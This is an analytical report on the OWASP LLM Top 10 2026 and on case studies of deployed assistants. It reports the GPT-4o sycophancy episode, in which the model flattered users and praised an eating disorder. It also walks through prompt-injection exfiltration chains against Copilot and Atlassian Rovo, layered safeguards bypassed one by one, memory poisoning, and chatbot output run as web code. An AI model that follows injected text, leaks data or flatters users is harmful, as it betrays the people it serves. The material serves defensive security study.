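Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security scanners, lists the changes and quotes the document at length.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (too much access or autonomy) | 6 | 3 |
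| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use and cost) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in document search) | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation, the two failures that matter most to the shop. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data.

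Prompt injection's first place therefore depends on the vote, and probably on a large lead in it. If OWASP had used a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti says the vote and the data fully agree on sensitive information disclosure, so it would have scored about 2 and taken first place. OWASP presumably weighted some finer measure, such as each risk's share of the vote.

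Improper output handling fell further than any other risk, even though OWASP widened the category to include links and images that an application loads automatically. Advait Patel, who runs a related OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. His explanation fits the rise of excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation, but it fits less well with hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses, which each dropped a place and still overtook output handling. Since the vote counts for most of the ranking, practitioners probably worry less about output handling than they did, perhaps because the fixes are well known, but the shop should still encode replies.

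OWASP's leaders also say they now have evidence for their main advice, to assume that the model will be fooled and limit the damage. Both the vote and the incidents indicate that excessive agency is a serious problem. But a count of incidents can show only that models with too much access cause harm, not how much harm limits would prevent. The experiments with CaMeL and similar designs are better evidence for that because they test the same attacks with and without the limits.

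### Why the records contain so few prompt injections

OWASP argues that few successful prompt injection attacks reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop them, which it calls a "defense effect". This may well be part of the answer, but a low count can't confirm it, because weak attackers or poor reporting would also produce one. Companies' own logs would be a better test, since they should contain many serious failed attempts if defences are responsible.

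Filters seem unlikely to account for most of the effect. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models learn to detect them. In the laboratory, adaptive attackers got past all twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. If defences are keeping the count down, it is probably by limiting what a model can access after an attack succeeds.

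There may also have been few serious attempts. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found tried to steal data. Google suggests that until recently such attacks were not worth the effort, because even a compromised AI system often failed to carry out the attacker's commands. It expects this to change as models become more capable and attackers automate their work. If Google is right, the low count reflects how attackers have behaved so far, and a company that treated it as evidence of good defences would be unprepared for more serious attempts.

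Many successful attacks may also go unreported. A customer whose address leaks through an image link sees a normal reply, so they have no reason to complain. A company that discovers the leak can fix it without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues say their collection is probably incomplete, partly because of confidentiality and poor reporting.

A false answer is easier to notice than a prompt injection, and the person it harmed often has a written copy. Suppose each kind of failure harms 1,000 people, and one in ten victims of a false answer reports it, compared with one in 200 victims of an injection. The records would contain 100 false answers and 5 injections. Publicity adds to the imbalance, since a chatbot's absurd reply makes a better news story than a faulty permission. The public AI Incident Database depends on voluntary submissions, and MIT's *Incident Overview* warns that this inevitably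 biases the sample.

The mix of databases also affects each risk's share of the incidents. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matched each risk on OWASP's 2025 list to entries in MITRE's catalogue of software flaws and found no equivalent for misinformation. A vulnerability database therefore has no natural category for a false answer, and most of OWASP's misinformation incidents presumably came from the database of harms. If OWASP had taken a larger proportion of its records from that database, misinformation would have made up more of the total, even if it were no more common in practice.

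Misinformation may still be a serious problem. OWASP argues that false answers now do more damage because other software acts on them, and the invented package names are an example. But the incident data can't show whether false answers are more common than prompt injections, or by how much.

### What counts as an incident

Collections of incidents also differ in what they include. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open dataset of 7,725 entries by the developer emmanuelgjr, includes real attacks, published flaws that attackers may never have exploited, and demonstrations by researchers. It also has an entry for each kind of test in one program that scans models for weaknesses. All of these are useful to someone designing tests, but the total is a poor measure of how often people were harmed, because a laboratory demonstration and a theft from a thousand customers each count as one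 entry.

Even with a clear definition, someone has to decide which risk each incident belongs to. Suppose a stranger's order note makes the shop's assistant leak addresses through an image link. The cause is prompt injection, and the result is disclosure of sensitive information. The assistant also had access to too many records, which is excessive agency, and the page loaded the image automatically, which is improper output handling. A news report would probably lead with the leaked addresses, so a classifier that had to choose one label might not record the injection.

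The way flaws are classified could account for part of the gap between OWASP's vote and its data. Wang and colleagues describe all 24 output flaws in their study as prompt injection leading to something else, such as code running on a server. A database that classified these flaws by their consequences would list them as code injection, SQL injection or cross-site scripting, and a search for prompt injection might find none of them.

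Careful readers also disagree about labels. The study's first two authors, who had three and five years of experience in security research, independently labelled a tenth of the reports. Their agreement score was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed the rules and clarified the categories, the score rose to 0.91 on a second batch. An automated classifier needs equally clear rules, and it often has only a short report to classify.

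Counting the vulnerabilities filed under CWE-1426, MITRE's entry for unvalidated model output, greatly understates how many exist. GCVE lists only three, while Wang and colleagues found 24 output flaws by reading reports from 77 projects. MITRE advises analysts to use older entries instead of CWE-1426. Part of the difference also arises because some of the 24 flaws were published before MITRE created the entry in 2024.

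One of the three cases may not belong under CWE-1426. In Mattermost, a workplace chat program, a plugin let users find out when others had read a channel. The description mentions missing permissions but not a model's output. Another Mattermost flaw fits the entry well, because the program did not restrict which sites its model could contact, so an attacker could use a prompt injection to send data out. A count based on searching for CWE-1426 would therefore miss most of the real cases and might include a wrong one.

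MITRE's advice still makes sense for repairs. A developer who reads "cross-site scripting" knows to encode the output, while "improper validation of generative AI output" could mean almost anything. But the older label omits the model's part in the flaw, which someone studying language model applications needs to know. A record can carry both labels. For example, the third case on GCVE's list, a flaw in Microsoft's programming tools GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, is filed under both CWE-1426 and an older entry for protection mechanism failures.

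## Case reports of attacks on deployed assistants

Detailed accounts of single flaws show how an attack gets past an application's checks better than incident counts do. One of the best-documented flaws is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Aim Security, a company that sold protection for AI systems, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and described it publicly that June. Its number in the public register of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

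### What an email from outside could reach

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. When an employee asks Copilot a question, the application first searches what that employee can open, including their mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. It adds the relevant passages to the prompt, and the model (GPT-4 at the time) answers from them. Only employees can question Copilot, but anyone can email them, and the search treated an outsider's email like any other source.

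The attacker needed no account or password. The researchers wrote a long email covering many common office subjects, so that Copilot might retrieve it when asked about any of them. Researchers call the attack zero-click because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email, so an attacker could not control when this would happen or be certain that it would.

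Once Copilot retrieved the email, the prompt contained both the company's documents and the email's instructions for what to do with them. Anything in that prompt was at risk, including earlier messages in the conversation. Files that Copilot could have opened but had not retrieved were not in the prompt.

### How loading a picture sends data out

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so an attacker had to get the stolen data out another way, such as through a web address. When a browser requests a picture, it sends the server the picture's full address, and most servers log these requests. If a model writes a picture address ending in a customer's phone number, the owner of that server can read the number in the log, even if the picture doesn't exist.

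A link can carry data in the same way, but it is less dangerous than a picture because somebody has to click on it, while browsers load pictures automatically. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024. A hostile email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, had a similar weakness, and Amazon responded by no longer displaying links.

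*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email led the agent to open a web address that contained data from the inbox. Because the agent ran on the provider's servers rather than the user's computer, the request might never appear in the user's browser records or their company's monitoring.

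Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products that all combined access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to send data out. Zenity Labs, which also sells AI security, said the techniques were 12 to 24 months old. Ravia called EchoLeak a "first" in a narrower sense. He said earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a hostile document or could extract only very limited data.

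### Why the checks failed together

Microsoft had not left Copilot unprotected. Four features stood between the email and the leak.

| Safeguard | What it did | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Looked for text that tries to instruct an AI system | Instructions that read like a request to the email's human recipient |
| Link removal | Deleted outside links and pictures from replies | Some valid but less common ways of writing them |
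| Browser policy | Let pictures load only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service that would fetch an address on any other site |
| Source references | Showed the user which documents an answer used | A source that the model had left out |

Ravia thinks the filter's task was inherently difficult, since a person could reasonably have thought the email was meant for them. He also blames a shortage of realistic training examples. The other failures had less to do with language. The link remover was ordinary code with an incomplete list of formats. The browser policy worked exactly as written, but it only required pictures to come from an approved site, which did not ensure that data stayed inside Microsoft. Amer, Kinczel and Long warn about enforcing the wrong policy exactly, as happened here.

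Layers of this kind can be weaker than they look if an attacker can see which check stopped an attempt. Suppose three independent checks each stop 90% of attempts. One attempt in 1,000 gets past all three, so an attacker who has to beat them all at once needs about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can work on one check at a time, keeping each solution once it works, needs about 10 attempts per check, or 30 in total. Ravia describes the research as proceeding roughly this way. The researchers first found a link that survived, then a picture, then an approved site that would pass the request on. The first such site, a SharePoint service, required the victim to accept an invitation, so they kept looking until they found one in Teams that did not.

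The leak was harmful because an outsider's text controlled where the company's data went, and none of the four safeguards addressed that combination. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and argues that an email from outside should not be able to draw on internal data. David C endorses a similar rule on privileges.

### What Microsoft repaired

Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company reported no attacks on customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

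Reddy and Gujral describe two changes to Copilot. It now strips pictures and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, which blocks the method the researchers used. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some contexts. The second change removes the cause, but an assistant that ignores outside email can't answer a question about what a supplier wrote yesterday.

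Reddy and Gujral think that strictly separating trusted from untrusted text could have blocked the attack. One way they suggest is to put outside text between labels, a method called delimiting, which Hines and colleagues tested and advised against. Because the application can identify which passages came from outside, a better option is for ordinary code to display the reply as plain text, with no pictures or clickable links, whenever the prompt contains such a passage. An email could still distort the answer, but displaying the answer would no longer send anything out.

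### The same assistant in 2026

Researchers described further leaks in Copilot products the following year. In January, Microsoft patched Reprompt, a one-click leak in the consumer version, according to The Next Web. On June 15, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack on the enterprise version's search that also needed one click from the victim. The data at risk included emails, meeting details, files and one-time login codes.

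The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that the link opened a genuine Microsoft address, so email filters were unlikely to block it. Copilot then received text from the address as though the employee had typed it. The page lacked a simple input check, such as showing the text and waiting for the employee to press Enter.

Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Copilot's output check ran too late, marking replies as plain text only once they were complete. While a reply was still appearing on the screen, the browser briefly treated an image reference in the text as a real image and requested it. Each piece of a reply has to be marked as plain text before it is displayed, because a request can't be recalled once the browser has sent it. The browser policy did not prevent the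 attack because it allowed requests to Bing, whose image search would fetch any address it received.

ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* states that Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability on its side and that there were no reports of real attacks.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published on August 18, concerns Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The researchers found the flaw partly by asking Copilot why it refused their requests and using its explanations to plan the next question. Again, one click could start a request the user had not written. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains that an attacker could get whatever the victim had told Copilot and, if the victim had linked Gmail or Google Drive, the contents of those too.

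CoSnitch also involved Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a hostile web page, the page could plant instructions in those notes, and the instructions remained after the user changed their password. An application should therefore check what it writes to memory at least as strictly as what it adds to a single prompt. Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025, about eight months before the fix, and found no evidence that anyone had abused it.

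The December case came from the team that had found EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, describes three chains that, like EchoLeak, begin with an email and need no click. They differ in how the data leaves:

- A picture in Copilot's reply sends the data through Bing to the attacker's server.
- Copilot creates a document that contains an address with the data in it, and Microsoft's own servers request that address when they process the new file.
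- Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs, sends the data directly.

The second chain shows why checking the conversation is not enough. In tests reported in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document, so a filter on the displayed reply would not have caught it. The third chain contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which said the interpreter had no inbound or outbound network access. A developer who relies on isolation therefore has to test it.

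Bing appears in both the June and the December cases, and it was on the list of approved picture sites that Ravia published in 2025. Within about two months of Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak, Cato's researchers reported leaks that included another route through Bing, and this one needed no click. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Microsoft repaired the interpreter on September 17, the documents on November 11 and the Bing route on November 15. A firmer repair would stop the service from fetching arbitrary addresses, or block the display of pictures whose addresses the model wrote.

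### A search switch that left the tool in place

Rovo is an assistant from Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration in which a user uploads a document containing a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo then adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site and opens that address without asking the user. The conversation afterwards looks normal.

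PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack, although in the demonstration the victim uploads the malicious file. The label fits better when the instruction arrives in a support ticket, another source PromptArmor lists.

The tool that opens web pages did not check where an address came from, so it accepted addresses that the model had composed. Developers could limit such a tool to the exact addresses that the user typed or a search engine returned. The choice of which page to open could still leak a little information, but not the text of a whole ticket.

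Atlassian lets companies turn off web search for Rovo, but PromptArmor found that the attack still worked with search off because Rovo kept the tool for opening search results. An administrator who had turned search off might reasonably have believed that Rovo could no longer contact outside sites. PromptArmor reported the problem on May 23, and Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number. The flaw was still open when PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images from its replies, which gives an attacker a second way to send data out.

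### Chatbot replies that ran as web code

In the Copilot and Rovo cases, the model's output made software fetch a resource. In two customer-service chatbots, the output ran as code in a browser because the page displayed it without encoding.

In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported a flaw in Lena, the assistant on Lenovo's website. Anyone could open the chat, and a customer's message could lead the model to include web code in its reply, which the site stored with the rest of the conversation. If the customer then asked for a human, a Lenovo employee opened the same conversation and the code ran in the employee's browser, where it could take the cookie that kept them logged in to the support system. Lenovo fixed the flaw before Cybernews published its account.

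Pen Test Partners, a British security testing company, described a similar fault in Eurostar's chatbot in December 2025. The code ran only in the tester's own browser, so it harmed nobody. The testers suspected that weak checks on conversation numbers could let an attacker reach other customers, but did not demonstrate this. They also found that the input filter checked only the latest message, while the server accepted the rest of the conversation from the user's browser, where the user could change it. A server that keeps its own copy of the conversation avoids this problem.

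Eurostar did not answer the first report in June 2025, and one of its managers later suggested that the testers' persistence looked like blackmail. Eurostar eventually fixed at least some of the flaws.

The same omission was much more serious at Lenovo because staff read the output. The invented shop's developers might encode replies on the customer's page but forget to do so on the screen where staff review difficult conversations. A hostile message there would be more useful to an attacker, since staff can see many customers' records.

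### Demonstrations and real attacks

All the cases so far were demonstrations by researchers, with no known victims. The table shows what an attacker would have needed and how each company responded.

| Case | Made public | What the attacker needed | Main missing check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | To send an email | Control over where a reply could send data | Fixed about four months after the report |
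| Lenovo | August 2025 | To use the public chat | Encoding on the staff's screen | Fixed before publication |
| Eurostar | December 2025 | To use the public chat | Encoding, and a check of the whole conversation | Some flaws fixed, after a dispute |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | One click by the victim | Encoding before display | Fixed on Microsoft's servers |
| CoSnitch | August 2026 | One click by the victim | Confirmation of a request that came from a link | Fixed about eight months after the report |
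| Rovo | 2026 | To get a hostile document or ticket to Rovo | Limits on addresses the model composes | Still open when published |
| ReLeak | December 2026 | To send an email | Control over three routes out | Fixed within four months |

Headlines often attribute researchers' work to hackers or attackers. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also refers to a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although Cato knew of no attacks on real targets. Two articles on the June case have similar headlines, *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) and *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026), but their summaries correctly credit Varonis or "researchers".

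Reddy and Gujral's study has a milder version of the problem. They call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in the subtitle, and write in the introduction that someone had "weaponized" prompt injection. The attack worked on a real product, but they report no evidence that criminals ever used the attack.

Creative Collaboration's *This Copilot vulnerability could expose emails, 2FA codes, and other sensitive data* (2026) mentions in passing that malicious actors had tricked Meta's AI support assistant that June into giving them access to some of Instagram's largest accounts. This is weak sourcing for a serious incident, but unlike the other cases, this one had victims. It also involved no hidden email or picture. An assistant that can hand over an account needs a tool that verifies ownership in ordinary code, so that persuading the assistant is not enough to gain access.

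### How much one case can establish

One successful demonstration on a live product proves that an attack path exists, and a fix by the vendor is good confirmation. The Rovo report has less support, because Atlassian had neither confirmed nor fixed the flaw when PromptArmor published, and the main evidence is PromptArmor's own screenshots and server logs. If Microsoft changes one component and the demonstration stops working, that component was necessary to the path, but other paths may remain, as the second route through Bing showed.

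One case can't show how often such attacks happen. Reddy and Gujral note that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, but these are businesses that might have been exposed to EchoLeak, and possibly none were attacked. Statements that nobody was harmed also vary in reliability. Microsoft's report that nobody exploited EchoLeak is some evidence, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records, although it has an interest in finding no attacks. Cato said only that it knew of no ReLeak victims, and it can't see what happens at most of Microsoft's customers. The line under the headline of Faisal's article presents Cato's statement as an assurance from Microsoft, while the text attributes it to Cato.

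The usual severity scoring system, CVSS, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily someone could exploit it and how bad the consequences could be, regardless of whether anyone has done so. Experts applying it disagree. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, although both agreed that the attacker needed no account and no action by the user. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5, despite calling the flaw critical, and the database gave it 7.5. The score for Microsoft's interpreter flaw in ReLeak rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review.

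The choice of cases is also skewed. Aim, Cato, Varonis, PromptArmor and Zenity all sell security products or services, and finding a leak in a famous assistant is good publicity. This affects which products researchers examine and which remedies they recommend, though it is no reason to doubt that the demonstrations worked, particularly where Microsoft issued a fix. Ravia, for example, explains how the attack got past Microsoft's filter, then ends by offering Aim's own real-time guardrail as protection against scope violations. He gives no test results for the guardrail, and an adaptive attacker may well get past it.

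The reports are most useful to the shop's developers as a list of things to test. They can put a harmless instruction in an order note and check whether any part of the system, including the staff's screen and the programs that process saved files, sends a request to a server they control.

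## Case reports of false and harmful answers that reached users

A deployed assistant can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and the second explains why the update had done well in testing.

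### A GPT-4o update that its test users liked

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. How the model behaves depends on the weight each signal gets.

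The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's account includes no comparison of models trained with and without each change.

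Before release, the update went through several kinds of check.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests, mostly of harm by malicious users | No reason to stop the release |
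| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good results. It released the update because the trial users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial measured approval partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well in such a trial whether or not its advice was good. Adding more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion without fixing this flaw.

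After the release, ChatGPT validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT praised the hunger. A content filter that checks for forbidden instructions could easily miss such a reply.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May.

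In that account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates.

The missing check was therefore a test of the model's output before release. Such a test was feasible because OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, though it had not made this research part of the release process. Checking each reply in use would have been harder, because agreeing with a user is often correct. Reading a sample of conversations from the trial, as the shop's staff would during a gradual release, might have revealed problems that did not show up in the ratings. Most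 of the harm fell on the users who received bad encouragement.

### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

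Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated it as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

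Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

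A third defence relied on the airline's contract terms and failed because Air Canada never produced them. Rivers ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total it uses, so the damages seem to be C$10 too low.)

No check compared the reply with the airline's policy. Such a check was clearly feasible, because the reply linked to the page that contradicted it. Inserting the exact policy text would have prevented the error, as with the shop's sixty-day return period. Moffatt bore the loss for fifteen months before the airline had to pay for most of it.

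The case is better evidence about a company's responsibility for its chatbot than about language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out, so an employee may have written the false answer in advance. Sookman (2024), a lawyer, describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and a company that did produce suitable contract terms might fare better.

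### Later disputes over false answers

A false answer can also harm someone who never used the chatbot. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, holding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact. The journalist knew of OpenAI's warnings about errors and neither believed nor published the claim. Moffatt, by contrast, had believed the chatbot and acted on its advice.

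The journalist had asked for a summary of a lawsuit that did not involve Walters, so checking the summary against the lawsuit would have exposed the error. Walters recovered no damages.

In August 2025, Meta settled a similar claim by the activist Robby Starbuck, who had sued because the company's chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The settlement did not establish whether Meta was at fault.

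Other claims are still allegations. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges inaccurate medical advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe and reliable, and cite dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice among the harms. If a court accepts that argument, a company's claims about its assistant may matter as much as the assistant's answers to individual users.

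Medical advice is also harder to check than an airline's fares. If people leave out important details, as they often did in Bean and colleagues' experiment, an answer can match a good medical source and still be wrong for the person who asked.

### Invented cases in court filings

Courts have produced the largest public record of false answers, because opponents and judges examine what lawyers file. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they at first stood by the decisions and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had persisted instead of correcting the record, and made them write to their client and to each judge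 whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The database generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on invented material, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes some exceptions where a court discussed suspected AI use without confirming it.

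The count is therefore a minimum, because it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October, but Lee openly includes suspected ones, so the total isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

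The entries seem fairly reliable. Stanford CIS (2025), a blog of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, started its analysis of American lawyers with 117 cases from the database and removed three. One was a duplicate, and in the other two the people at fault were representing themselves.

The number of cases appears to be falling. Charlotin has recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. The latest figures will probably rise, though, because old cases keep coming to light. The database had 1,455 entries in mid-May and gained 879 by late November. If cases were spread evenly over the second quarter, about 700 of the new entries are cases from after mid-May, and the other 180 or so are older.

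Even so, a fall in cases would be notable, because more lawyers are using AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

The errors may also be getting harder to notice. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US appeals court as saying in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Because the cited case exists, a judge has to read it to discover that it doesn't contain the quotation.

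The missing check for wholly invented cases is a lookup in court records. Hicks's employer, the non-profit Free Law Project, offers free tools for this. Ordinary code can confirm that a case exists and, with the full text, that a quotation appears in it. Deciding whether the case supports the lawyer's argument requires judgment. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. The lookup is more dependable for court cases than for software packages, because an attacker can't easily add an invented judgment to a court's records.

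The person who filed the document usually faces the consequences. Most cases in the database involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. In Maine in 2023, a court dismissed one such person's complaint against the mortgage company Fannie Mae and ordered them to pay legal fees after finding two invented cases in the filings. Opponents and judges also spend time looking for decisions that do not exist.

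### New York City's business chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to help business owners understand city rules. Two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in early 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that in these tests the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, and suggested that landlords could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and could not give the correct minimum wage.

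The city kept the chatbot running. It improved some answers, made its warnings more prominent, and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. THE CITY (2024) reported that the page now described the chatbot as "a beta product" and instructed users to double-check its answers through the links provided and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The chatbot was still giving unlawful advice at that point.

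More than a year later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) described other faults. The chatbot declined to answer a question about business waste, then answered it in detail when asked again. It gave no useful reply to a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but it did when the wording was "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the results. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

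The city's technology office replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate and that only about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors had reported that 71% of feedback was negative. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of which were negative. That is 71% of the ratings but about 2.3% of the questions. Neither percentage measures how often the answers were wrong. Reading the lower one as a measure of dissatisfaction assumes that everyone who left no rating was satisfied, while the higher one may exaggerate the problem because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating.

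The auditors also disputed the 95% accuracy figure. They calculated that accuracy for August would have been between 84.8% and 92.7% if the office had divided by the number of questions asked. Both figures rely on the office's own grading, and its report for that month recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors easily found some. A better measure would be the accuracy of a random sample of replies, checked by someone who knows city law.

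Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had removed it by 4 February. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

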